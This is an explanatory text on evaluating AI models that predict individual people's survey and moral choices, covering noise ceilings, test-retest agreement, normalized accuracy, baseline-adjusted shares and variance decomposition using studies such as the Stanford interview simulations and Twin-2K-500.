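Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they predict brain activity, because the same sound produces a somewhat different recording each time a person hears it. They call the resulting limit on a model's score a noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, by Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), gives it as the square root of the ratio of true variance to observed variance, which is Spearman's √*ρ*. One way to estimate it is to split the recordings into two halves, correlate them, and adjust for each half having less data than the whole.

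The estimate depends on which kinds of noise the repetitions include. A brain area's response can differ between runs of the same scanner session. In simulations, Lage-Castellanos and colleagues found that ignoring this variation made the noise estimate too low and the ceiling estimate too high. A tester who repeats the woman's questions only within one session risks the same error, because her mood that day affects both answers. The resulting ceiling is too high for predicting her choices on another day.

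They also point out that this kind of ceiling assumes unlimited data for fitting the model. Even if a model of the woman has exactly the right features, fitting it to only 300 of her choices will leave its weights slightly wrong, so it will score below the ceiling. Collecting more of her choices would therefore reduce some of the shortfall without a better kind of model.

Noise ceilings can also come from disagreement between people, and these don't apply to a model of one person. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* (Snoek, Jack and colleagues, 2023) tested theories about which facial movements people read as anger, fear and other emotions. Each participant labelled 2,400 animated faces. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the theories averaged 0.68, against an average ceiling of 0.88. The ceiling was below 1 because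 participants disagreed about how to label the same face, and a theory that uses only the face has to predict the same label for everyone.

A model of one participant could score above that ceiling by learning how she in particular reads faces. A tester who set the ceiling for the kidney cases from how often different people agree would be treating the woman's own values as noise.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) applies Spearman's correction to whole societies. The noise comes from surveying only some of each society's people, and the researchers measured it by splitting the respondents in two. The average ceiling for correlation was 0.90, so about a fifth of the variation between societies in the survey was noise (1 − 0.90² = 0.19). This ceiling doesn't measure how consistent any individual is.

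### Models that outperform the person they copy

Spearman's rule gives a rough estimate of how much Goldberg's formulas could have improved on the clinical psychologists by removing the noise in their ratings. The typical formula's output correlated 0.77 with the psychologist's ratings, which correlated 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses. If everything the formula left out had been noise unrelated to the diagnoses, the formula would have correlated 0.28/0.77, or about 0.36, with the diagnoses. Its actual correlation was only 0.31, so it probably also left out some sound judgment that a weighted sum cannot express. The estimate is rough because it treats figures for the typical psychologist as if they all belonged to one person.

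A model can also predict the woman's next kidney choice better than her last answer does, because it can leave out the noise in that answer. Ahn and colleagues found that people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered only 58% of the stable part of what was specific to each person on each question. A perfect model would recover all of it. If she picks her usual option 80% of the time, a single earlier answer predicts her next one correctly 68% of the time. The majority of three earlier answers is right about 74% of the time, and a perfect model is right 80% of the time.

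Suppose she gives her usual answer to each yes/no question with probability *p*, and a real model picks that usual answer on a share *s* of the questions. The model is right with probability *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*), so it predicts her answers better than her earlier answers do only when *s* is greater than *p*. If she gives her usual answer 80% of the time, the model has to pick it on more than 80% of the questions. If she gives it 95% of the time, the model has to pick it on more than 95%, so a less consistent person's earlier answers are easier to beat.

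The language models tested so far have generally not predicted people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. In the study by Park and colleagues, the most accurate model was one they had fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers. It matched 75.2% of people's survey answers, while people matched 79.5% of their own when asked again.

A model that did beat 79.5% would not necessarily know people's values better than they do. Goldberg's formula matched an independent fact more closely than the psychologist did. A value model only matches the person's next answer more closely, and that answer is itself noisy. If the woman considers a case carefully and disagrees with the model, the model's better average record does not prove that she is wrong about that case.

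### When the derivation fails

If the woman remembers some of her first answers, her agreement with herself rises, and so does the estimated ceiling. Suppose she gives her usual answer 80% of the time, but in the retest she remembers half of her first answers and repeats them. Her agreement rises from 68% to 84%, and the formula then puts the ceiling between 84% and 91%, though the true figure is still 80%. Hill and colleagues could spot three people who had copied all their ratings, but someone who remembers only some of them is hard to spot.

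Neuroscientists who play stories to people have a related difficulty, because people process a story differently the second time they hear it. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* therefore estimates the ceiling from other listeners' brain activity. That works if people's brains respond alike, but it won't work for a value model, which is meant to capture how one person differs from others.

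Real changes of mind have the opposite effect. Suppose the woman never wavers but changes her view on a tenth of the questions between the two sessions. Her agreement is 90%, and the formula gives a ceiling between 90 and 95%. But a model that matched her views at the first session would predict every choice she made then. If the retest correlation is a lower bound on reliability, as Bang and colleagues treat it, its square root is a lower bound on the highest correlation a model could reach.

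If the model has to predict choices from the second session using only information from the first, the changes limit its score to 90% unless something she said earlier helps predict them. The time between test and retest should therefore match the time between the model's information about her and the choices it predicts.

The same error can also affect many answers given on the same day. If the woman is irritable one morning, she may judge heavy drinkers more harshly in every pair she sees. When she is retested a week later, that harshness counts as noise. But a model fitted to a random 80% of that morning's choices can learn the harshness and predict the other 20% better because of it. The model can then score above a ceiling based on the retest without representing her lasting values any better.

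Other errors recur every time she answers. If she always misreads "drinks per day" as "drinks per week", her answers will be just as consistent as if she had read the question correctly. The ceiling for predicting those answers will be accurate, but a model that reaches it will have learned her misreading along with her values.

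## Normalized accuracy and how to read it

A tester who has both the model's score and the person's test-retest agreement can combine them in one figure:

normalized accuracy = model's accuracy / person's test-retest agreement

If a model predicts 78 of a woman's 100 held-out choices, and she repeats 85 of them in a retest, the model's normalized accuracy is 78/85, or 92%. At 100%, the model would match her original answers as often as she does in the retest. Dividing by her retest agreement partly adjusts for her inconsistency, but not for how easy her choices were to predict. If the majority's choice matched 76 of her answers, predicting it every time would give a normalized accuracy of 89%.

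### The 85% and the 88%

Normalized accuracy became well known through the first version of the Stanford interview study, released by Park and colleagues in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They used GPT-4o to predict how each of 1,052 Americans had answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey. Given the interview transcripts, the model matched 68.85% of the answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the normalized accuracy of 85% reported in the abstract.

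The same version also reported 71% for simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and 70% for simulations given a short paragraph the participant had written about themselves. The two-hour interview therefore added about 14 points to the 71%, far less than a reader who sees only the 85% would probably assume.

A second large study reported a similar ratio. In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) introduced Twin-2K-500, the public dataset that the Columbia mega-study later built on. Its 2,058 participants answered 500 questions in three sessions about a week apart. In a fourth session, they repeated 88 of them, two to four weeks after first answering them. Forty of these were decisions about whether to buy a product at a stated price, and the other 48 came from 16 classic experiments on biased judgment.

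The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini each participant's answers to the remaining questions and had it predict their answers to the 88 held-out questions. The model scored 71.72% and the participants scored 81.72% on the retest, so the ratio was about 88%.

The study measures accuracy as an exact match on two-way choices and as closeness on everything else, so random answers score 59.17%, a normalized accuracy of 72%. Each of the 17 tasks counts equally, so a single question about a vaccine has as much weight as all 40 purchases together.

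The twins did badly on the vaccine question, which described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of the people who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. A value model that makes this mistake has missed a moral view that nearly half the sample holds, but its average over 17 tasks can still look good.

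### The Stanford study in its current version

Park and colleagues have since rerun their simulations on the same data with Claude Opus 5.5, dropping the 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. A survey firm had recruited adults to match the US population on age, gender, race, region, education and party, and they did the interview and the survey in June and July 2024. The AI interviewer followed a script covering people's life stories, families, health, money, politics and religion. Sociologists had written the script for another project, which kept the researchers from tailoring the interview to the test.

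The firm reports that 1,458 people completed the first round and 1,052 of them completed the retest. The results include only those 1,052, so the retest figure applies to people who were willing to come back, as in the kidney studies.

On the remaining 150 questions, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Always predicting the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 matched 60.4% when it had only demographic details, 69.4% when it had the interview, and 72.8% when it had both the interview and the participant's other survey answers. The fine-tuned version of the smaller Qwen3.5-27B did best, matching 75.2%.

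Much of the rise in normalized accuracy since 2024 comes from the newer language model. By the researchers' own calculation, the interview simulation scores 83% on the 150 questions with GPT-4o and 88% with Claude Opus 5.5. Adding the survey answers raises this to 92%. The new version no longer leads with these ratios. Its main text gives raw accuracy next to the retest figure, and the ratios are in a supplementary table.

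Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the subject. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile, which develops AI simulations of human behavior, and Robb Willer owns equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst co-founded Prior Foundry, which uses AI to simulate populations. They declare that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterward. Their code and aggregate results are public, and other academics can apply for individual participants' scores.

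### Taking the baseline into account

The baseline-adjusted share measures how far the model gets from the baseline towards the ceiling:

baseline-adjusted share = (model's accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

For the Stanford simulation with both kinds of input, using the retest figure as the ceiling, this is (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5/20.2, or about 67%. The same calculation for the other predictions gives:

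| Prediction | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Baseline-adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
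| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A prediction that uses nothing about the person has a normalized accuracy of 75%. All the simulations therefore score in the narrow range between 75% and 95%, which makes a large difference in what a model knows about someone look small. Going from demographics to the interview adds 11 points of normalized accuracy but 45 points of baseline-adjusted share.

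The 5% for demographics probably understates how well demographics can predict a person's answers. The baseline comes from participants' actual answers, while the language model had to estimate the typical answer. Errors in that estimate may have cancelled out whatever accuracy the model gained from a person's age and politics.

The 67%, however, is probably too high. Under the assumptions of the previous section, the retest figure is the lowest possible ceiling, and the highest is about 89%. With a ceiling of 89%, the share would be 13.5/29.7, or about 45%, so the fairest summary is that the simulation covers 45 to 67% of the distance. Normalized accuracy has the same problem, since dividing 72.8 by 89 gives 82% instead of 92%.

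The share also depends heavily on the baseline. Random guessing matches 35.2% of the answers. With that as the baseline, the simulation's share rises from 67% to 85%, and always predicting the most common answer gets a share of 54%. A share is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the baseline. Park and colleagues name theirs for their personality questionnaire, reporting that adding the interview and survey answers closed 59% of the gap in correlation between the demographic simulation and the participants' own retest.

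### The same measure in economics

Economists call this measure completeness. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, describe it as the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures. Their working paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), defines it in terms of errors:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

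If error means the share of wrong predictions, each error is 1 minus an accuracy, and the 1s cancel, leaving the baseline-adjusted share. For the Stanford simulation, the errors are 40.7% for the most common answer, 27.2% for the model and 20.5% for the retest, so the share is again 13.5/20.2.

The economists wanted a measure that accounts for how predictable the outcome is. They point out that 55% accuracy would be remarkable for predicting whether a stock will rise from its past returns, but terrible for predicting the motion of the Earth. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people value gambles, had a mean squared error of 67 in their tests. Yet it was 95% complete, meaning that a better model using the same information could hardly have improved on it. The best model of how people try to produce random sequences was only 24% complete. *Using Machine Learning to Generate,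 Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several later papers have also found economic models to be nearly complete.

A completeness test differs from a test of a value model mainly in how it finds the lowest achievable error. It groups all cases with the same recorded features and finds the best single prediction for each group. This works when there are many observations for every combination of features, and it gives the best prediction possible *from those features*. If the features describe only the gamble, disagreement between people counts as unpredictable noise, so a model that treats everyone alike could be 100% complete.

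The demographic simulation shows why a model of one person needs a ceiling based on that person's own answers. The simulation might predict almost as well as anyone could from age, gender, race and politics, which would make it nearly complete in the economists' sense. But it covers only about 5% of the distance to the participants' own consistency.

Fudenberg and colleagues found that a model's completeness can also change with the cases included in the experiments. A baseline-adjusted share likewise describes only the set of questions tested, so a model that gets 67% on a general social survey could get much less on kidney cases.

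### Averaging ratios and dividing by very small numbers

A tester can calculate normalized accuracy for a group by dividing the average accuracy by the average retest agreement, as in the table above, or by calculating a ratio for each person and averaging the ratios. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time about each of two people, who repeat 70% and 90% of their answers. Dividing the averages gives 60/80, or 75%. The individual ratios are 86% and 67%, which average 76%. Averaging the ratios tends to give a higher result because retest agreement below the group average raises a person's ratio more than agreement equally far above it lowers one.

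Park and colleagues average the ratios, so they report 77% for the demographic simulation and 88% for the interview simulation, while the table above has 76% and 87%. Such differences hardly matter for the survey, because nobody's retest agreement on it is close to zero.

The choice between dividing the averages and averaging the individual ratios matters much more for correlations. On the personality questionnaire, the simulation with both kinds of input had an average correlation of 0.86 with the participants' scores, and the participants' retest correlation was 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.91. The average of the individual ratios is 1.00, which would suggest that the simulation predicts people's personality scores as well as people reproduce them on a retest.

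This happens because each participant's correlation uses only five numbers, one for each personality trait. Someone with similar scores on all five traits can easily have a retest correlation near zero by chance. If that correlation is 0.1 and the simulation's is 0.5, that person's ratio is 5. In the 2024 version, the ratios for personality averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 1.88, so some participants' ratios must have been far outside any sensible range.

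Normalization also fails when the score is an average error and the person repeats every answer exactly. Their retest error is then zero, and the model's error can't be divided by zero. Park and colleagues therefore don't normalize errors.

Perfect repetition is awkward for correlations as well. Researchers often average correlations after applying Fisher's transformation,

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

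which is infinite when *r* = 1. Park and colleagues replace a correlation of exactly 1 with 0.999999, which makes *z* about 7.25. A correlation of 0.95 has a *z* of only 1.83, so one perfectly consistent participant has about as much influence on the average as four typical ones. If the researchers had chosen 0.999 instead, *z* would be 3.8, and the average retest correlation would be lower.

Dividing the averages avoids most of these problems. A tester studying only one person has a single ratio, and should be wary of it if the retest figure is based on only a few numbers.

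### Inconsistent people can look well modeled

Normalized accuracy can correctly exceed 100%, because a model can match a person's answers more often than she repeats them. It also tends to be higher for people who contradict themselves more.

Suppose two women answer a long list of yes/no questions. One gives her usual answer 98% of the time and the other 75% of the time. Each woman's model picks her usual answer on 85% of the questions, so the two models are equally good at predicting usual answers. The public is evenly divided on every question, so the baseline is 50%.

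| | Steady woman | Wavering woman |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her usual answer | 98% | 75% |
| Model's accuracy | 83.6% | 67.5% |
| Test-retest agreement | 96.1% | 62.5% |
| Normalized accuracy | 87% | 108% |
| Baseline-adjusted share, with retest agreement as the ceiling | 73% | 140% |
| Baseline-adjusted share, with the true ceiling | 70% | 70% |

The model of the wavering woman is right less often, but its normalized accuracy is 21 points higher. Subtracting the baseline makes the distortion worse if the tester still uses her retest agreement as the ceiling. With the true ceilings, 98% and 75%, both models get 70%. This holds generally. If a woman gives her usual answer with probability *p*, and the model picks that answer on a share *s* of the questions, then

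[*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) − ½] / (*p* − ½) = 2*s* − 1

and her consistency, *p*, disappears from the result. Real questions won't all have the same *p*, but the tester can still use the range for the ceiling from the previous section, which is much better than using the retest figure alone.

In the extreme case, a man answers every question by tossing a coin. On average, any model predicts half his answers correctly and he repeats half of them on a retest, so even random guessing has a normalized accuracy of 100%. His baseline-adjusted share is 0/0, which is appropriately undefined because there is nothing about him to learn. A tester should not report a share for anyone whose retest agreement isn't clearly above the baseline.

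In the results that Park and colleagues published in 2024, the standard deviation across participants was 6.0 percentage points for the simulation's accuracy, 8.1 points for retest agreement, and 11 points for normalized accuracy, the ratio of the two. By a rough calculation, the ratio would vary about this much if accuracy and retest agreement were almost unrelated. In that case, slightly more than half of the variation in the ratio came from the participants' consistency, and it would mostly be a mistake to rank people by normalized accuracy to see whom the simulation models best.

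### Retests that don't fit the test

Normalized accuracy divides a model's accuracy by the person's consistency on a retest, so anything that lowers the retest figure makes the model look better. If the Stanford participants had rushed through the second survey and repeated only 70% of their answers, the same simulation's normalized accuracy would have been 104%. Waiting two years before the retest would also have raised it, since more people would have changed their minds.

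The retest also has to use the same questions as the test. Peng and colleagues first reported that their twins scored 0.748 and wrote that this "compares favorably" with a retest figure of 0.817. That figure came from Twin-2K-500, which used the same panel but different tasks. Dividing 0.748 by 0.817 would give 92%, but the new questions were easier to score well on. Random answers scored 0.629 on them, compared with 0.592 on the original tasks, so participants might have scored higher than 0.817 if they had answered the new questions twice.

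Even if 0.817 were the right figure, the result would look very different after accounting for the baseline. Twins based only on demographics scored 0.746, which is 0.071 below 0.817. The full twins closed 0.002 of that gap, or about 3%.

Mismatches can also arise within one study, so a tester who removes questions from the test has to remove them from the retest too. When Park and colleagues removed the 27 overlapping questions, retest agreement fell from 81.25% to 79.5%, because most of those questions were about plain facts, which people rarely get wrong. If they had kept the old retest figure, the interview simulation's ratio would have been 85% instead of 87%.

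The word "normalized" can also cause confusion. Closeness is also normalized, but by the range of the scale, so a paper can call it "normalized accuracy" even if no one took a retest. Someone comparing studies could also mistake the Columbia twins' 75% and Stanford's 92% for the same measure. The easiest way to check is to look for a second round of answers. If the participants answered only once, the figure isn't adjusted for their inconsistency.

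### First-session and second-session answers

Park and colleagues scored their simulations against the answers that participants gave in the first session, which is also when the participants gave the interview and the other survey answers. They then checked what would happen if they used the answers from two weeks later instead:

| Simulation's input | First-session answers | Second-session answers | Change |
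|---|---|---|---|
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 70.7% | −2.1 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 67.7% | −1.6 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 68.5% | −0.9 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 59.5% | −0.2 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 60.3% | −0.1 |

The scores barely changed for the two simulations given the least information about the person, and fell most for the two that used other survey answers. If the participants had simply answered more carelessly the second time, all five scores should have fallen.

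One likely explanation is that answers from the same session share a passing mood, like the irritable morning in the previous section. If an argument with her bank has made a woman's answers about companies and trust more negative, a model that sees those answers can correctly predict a low answer about banks, but only for that day. A demographic simulation can't detect the argument from her age and party, so it has no such advantage to lose when she answers again later.

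Lasting changes of mind would produce a similar pattern, because a detailed record of someone's views goes out of date faster than her age or race does. Two sessions aren't enough to separate these explanations, but either one would make the first-session score too optimistic for someone who wants to use the model later.

The second-session score is also fairer to divide by the retest figure. Test-retest agreement shows how well a person's first-session answers predict her second-session answers. A simulation scored on the second session predicts those same answers, using information from the same day as the first session. Its normalized accuracy is 70.7/79.5, or 89%, instead of 92%. The baseline-adjusted share falls from 67% to 56% if the most common answer does about as well on the second session as on the first, as the demographic simulation did.

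The choice of session also affects which input looks better. On first-session answers, the interview and the survey answers were practically tied. On second-session answers, the interview was ahead by 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.57 to 1.13). A person's other survey answers may better predict how she answers the same day, while an interview may be slightly better at predicting how she answers later.

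### What to report

A report on a value model should give the raw score, the baseline, the retest agreement and both ratios. It should also name the baseline, state whether accuracy means exact matches or closeness, and give the time between the model's information and the answers it predicts. For the Stanford simulation with both kinds of input, that comes to:

| | First-session answers | Second-session answers |
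|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (exact matches) | 72.8% | 70.7% |
| Baseline (most common answer) | 59.3% | about 59% (assumed) |
| Test-retest agreement after two weeks | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Normalized accuracy | 92% | 89% |
| Baseline-adjusted share, with retest agreement as the ceiling | 67% | about 56% |

Both ratios need intervals, which testers usually compute with the bootstrap. For one person, the tester draws 100 questions at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates both ratios. After doing this a thousand times, the tester reports the range of the middle 95% of results for each ratio. Each question's three outcomes (whether the model, the baseline and the person's second answer matched her first) have to stay together, because all three tend to match on the same questions. For a large group, the tester resamples people instead, or both people and questions if the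 result is meant to apply to other questions too.

With one person, these intervals are wide. Suppose the model matches 78 of the woman's 100 answers, the majority's choice matches 60, and she repeats 85 when asked again. The model's normalized accuracy is 78/85, or 92%, and with a plausible overlap among the three, its 95% interval is roughly 80 to 100%. The baseline-adjusted share is 18/25, or 72%, with an interval of roughly 40 to 105%. The share is less precise because it divides one small difference by another, and each could easily be off by several points.

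## Separating what is particular to the person from what most people answer

A model can come close to people's retest accuracy without using any information about them as individuals. Ahn and colleagues recalculated the Twin-2K-500 results and added a baseline that predicts the item mean, which is the average answer other people gave to the question. The twins reached 89% of the participants' retest accuracy, about what their developers had reported, while the item mean reached 93%.

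A baseline-adjusted share would show this problem, but not whether the twins had missed noise, which no model can predict, or settled views that a better model could learn. To find out, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

In this invented example, three people rate from 0 to 10 how far they agree with three rules for allocating kidneys, and rate them again a month later. Each cell shows both ratings:

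| | Parents of young children should come first | Younger patients should come first | Heavy drinkers should wait longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9, 9 | 5, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Ben | 4, 4 | 9, 7 | 4, 6 |
| Carla | 5, 5 | 7, 8 | 2, 1 |
| Item mean | 6, 6 | 7, 7 | 4, 4 |

The decomposition has three steps:

answer = item mean + deviation

deviation = stable signal + noise

stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

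Anna first gives the rule about drinkers a 6. The item mean is 4, so her deviation is +2. A month later she gives it a 5, a deviation of +1. The stable signal is the part of a deviation that recurs, and the rest is noise. The person signal is someone's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, and the person-by-item signal is what remains of the stable signal on each question after subtracting that tendency.

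Nobody can observe these parts directly in a real study. In the example, the stable signals behind the ratings are:

| | Person signal | Person-by-item: parents | Person-by-item: younger patients | Person-by-item: drinkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Ben | 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Carla | −1 | +1 | +1 | −2 |

Anna's first rating of the rule about drinkers is therefore 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, with no noise, and her second is 4 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 5, with noise of −1. A value model mainly needs the person-by-item signal. Knowing that Anna agrees with most statements does not help much, but her unusually low concern for the patient's age could change who she thinks should get a kidney.

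We can't observe the parts directly, but we can estimate their sizes from the repeated ratings. The nine squared deviations add up to 30 on each occasion. We then multiply each person's first deviation on a question by their second. Anna's deviations are +3, −2 and +2 the first time and +3, −1 and +1 the second, so her products are 9, 2 and 2. All nine products add up to 24. Noise on one occasion is unrelated to noise on the other, so on average it cancels out of these products and leaves the stable signal. The stable signal therefore accounts for an estimated 24/30, or 80%, of the variance.

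To estimate the person signal, we average each person's deviations over the three questions. The averages are +1, 0 and −1 on both occasions. Multiplying each person's two averages gives products with a mean of 2/3, which is 20% of the variance. That leaves 60% for the person-by-item signal and 20% for noise.

The noise in the three-person example cancels exactly because the example was built that way. Real data have gaps and chance imbalances, so Ahn and colleagues used a generalizability-theory model, a statistical method for dividing the variance in repeated measurements among its sources. The method compares how strongly different pairs of deviations vary together. A person's answers to the same question on different days share both the person signal and the person-by-item signal, while their answers to different questions on different days share only the person signal. If their answers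 to different questions vary together more strongly on the same day, the excess reflects a passing mood, which counts as noise. The model finds the variances that best fit all these relationships at once.

A tester can apply the same idea to one woman's kidney choices if other people have judged the same pairs. If 90% of them choose patient A, her choosing A is a deviation of +0.1 and her choosing B is −0.9. For each pair she judged twice, the tester multiplies her two deviations, then averages the products across pairs to estimate how much of her departure from other people is stable. Since the labels A and B are arbitrary, she should have no general tendency to favor one label, and nearly all of her stable signal is specific to particular pairs.

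### What language models recover

Ahn and colleagues applied the first step to four public datasets. They compared each model's accuracy with that of the item mean, then measured the share of the variance in people's deviations that the model's predicted deviations explained (the squared correlation between the two):

| Dataset | Language model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Deviation variance explained |
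|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 American election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social-science experiments | Socrates, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean did best every time, but like the demographic lookup table, it had the advantage of using real answers to the test questions. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1's average answer to a question differed from the human average by about 9 points out of 100. The last column is fairer to the models but still puts them at some disadvantage. Centring GPT-4.1's predictions on its own averages instead of the human ones raises its figure from 4.4% to 5.7%.

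The election survey has the highest figure, but it is based on only four questions, and nearly all of the success came from two of them, party and ideology. GPT-3's predictions explained 0.05% of the variance in patriotism.

The small amount of variance that the models explain is real. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the predictions never explained more than 0.04% of the variance.

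Only Twin-2K-500 asked people the same questions twice, so it is the only one of the four datasets that can separate stable signal from noise. On 49 of its questions, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable:

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
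| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the person-by-item signal has a standard deviation of about 19 points, compared with about 7 for the person signal and 16 for noise. People's settled views on particular questions are therefore the largest part of how their answers differ from the average, and the model missed about nine tenths of that part. The person's earlier answer misses some of it too, because it contains noise.

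Earlier answers are an unfair standard for a model that has to predict answers it has never seen. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, a weighted formula that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise when it has many inputs. The regression used the same records about each participant as the language model, and learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. It explained 15.4% of deviation variance in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, and 9.0% in the mega-study, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1.

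The records thus contained useful information that the language models did not use, although the regression also used other people's answers. Even the regression explained only about a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500. The records may lack the information needed to explain the rest, or the rest may depend on combinations of answers that a weighted sum cannot express.

The results also varied by topic. The model recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about participants' own support for government policies, but less than a hundredth on 29 questions about other matters, even though participants' views on those were nearly as stable.

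The person-by-item signal can include patterns shared by a group. For example, if liberals support one policy more than conservatives do and another policy less, that difference is part of the signal because it changes from question to question. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 recovered 3.1 percentage points of deviation variance in this part from demographic details alone and 4.3 points from everything known about the person, so most of what it recovered was available from demographics.

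Fine-tuning reduced recovery of the person-by-item signal in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model with its untuned version. Recovery fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points of deviation variance in the mega-study and from 5.7 to 0.5 points in Twin-2K-500. In the mega-study, the fine-tuned model's answers varied almost as much as people's, but the variation poorly matched how particular people differed on particular items. Its average answers also moved further from the human averages.

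*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found the same pattern with six other language models on Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations across people on the same question were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers. Correlations across questions for the same person were much higher, but predicting the average answer to each question can produce that result.

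### Why the Stanford simulations did better

The Stanford results seem to contradict this. Given both the interview and the survey answers, the simulation beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, and fine-tuning helped. Ahn and colleagues point out that the 2024 version of the Stanford study did not report the most common answer as a baseline, but the current version does, so the difference still needs explaining.

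One possible reason is that the Stanford study counts exact matches on its survey questions, while the accuracy scores in the four datasets mostly give credit for closeness. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, and a model predicts the right answer for 20% of questions and picks at random for the rest. It gets 36% exact matches, compared with 20% for always predicting the same answer. But its closeness score is 0.68, below the 0.70 from always predicting the middle of the scale. Its predictions explain 4% of the variance, about as much as GPT-4.1 explained in the mega-study.

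Scoring could therefore explain some of the contradiction, but other results from Park and colleagues show that it doesn't explain all of it. On the personality questionnaire, which they scored by distance, the simulation with both inputs had an average error of 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.65 for predicting the sample mean. The Stanford simulations were also much better than the mega-study's at telling people apart when measured by correlation across people. The interview simulation's correlation was 0.56 for personality traits and 0.67 for six survey questions answered with a number, while the mega-study's average was about 0.2.

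The interviews are not the main reason either, because the Stanford simulation did as well with survey answers alone as with the interview alone. Both versions beat guessing the most common answer by about 10 points. Nobody has interviewed the Columbia participants in the same way, so interviews might still have helped with their tasks.

A better explanation is that the Stanford inputs, which included other answers to the same survey, were closer to the test questions than the Columbia records were. The better results on policy questions in Twin-2K-500 fit this explanation. Zhang and Ma's results also fit it. They had language models predict answers to a personality questionnaire, and the models did nearly as well with a selection of the answers most relevant to personality as with the full set, but much worse with demographic details alone.

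Statistical models trained on each dataset also suggest that the Stanford inputs contained more information about the answers being predicted. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on other participants' answers to each target question, giving them the person's demographics and remaining survey answers. The trees matched 72.6% of answers, about two thirds of the way from the score for always guessing the most common answer to the participants' own retest score. The ridge regression used similar information but explained only a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500. The methods and measures differ, but the gap between the two results is large.

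The Stanford language model also made better use of the information it was given. Its prompted simulation scored 72.8%, about the same as the trees, without learning from anyone else's answers to the target questions. In the Columbia datasets, the language models explained only a third to a half as much variance as the ridge regression. Claude Opus 5.5 may be better at this, or it may be easier to infer one survey answer from another than a purchase from a personality score.

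Much of the disagreement about fine-tuning comes from whether the model was trained on the target questions. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the same questions it would predict, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they gave the model only demographic details, its accuracy after the same training was 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on rich information about each person. In the mega-study, by contrast, the developers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to earlier questions and tested it on new studies.

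The social-science experiments show how poorly such training can carry over to new studies. One version of Socrates explained 7.6% of deviation variance in the 170 studies used to train it, but only 0.7% in 40 others. The version in the table above, trained by a different method, explained 3.7% and 1.8%. GPT-4o-mini, without training on these studies, explained 1.5% and 1.8%. The high figures for the training studies may partly reflect memorised answers, but training did little or nothing to improve the results on the other 40.

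The fine-tuned twins in Twin-2K-500 are harder to explain. Their developers trained GPT-4.1-mini on 500 "labeled personas" and released its predictions for the 1,557 other participants in the analysis. This suggests that the training examples included answers to the target questions. If so, training on those answers made the model worse, but the developers did not report enough about the training to check this.

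Training on the target questions cannot explain why the Stanford simulations beat the most common answer. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that answer without such training, and untuned Qwen3.5-27B beat it by almost 10 points.

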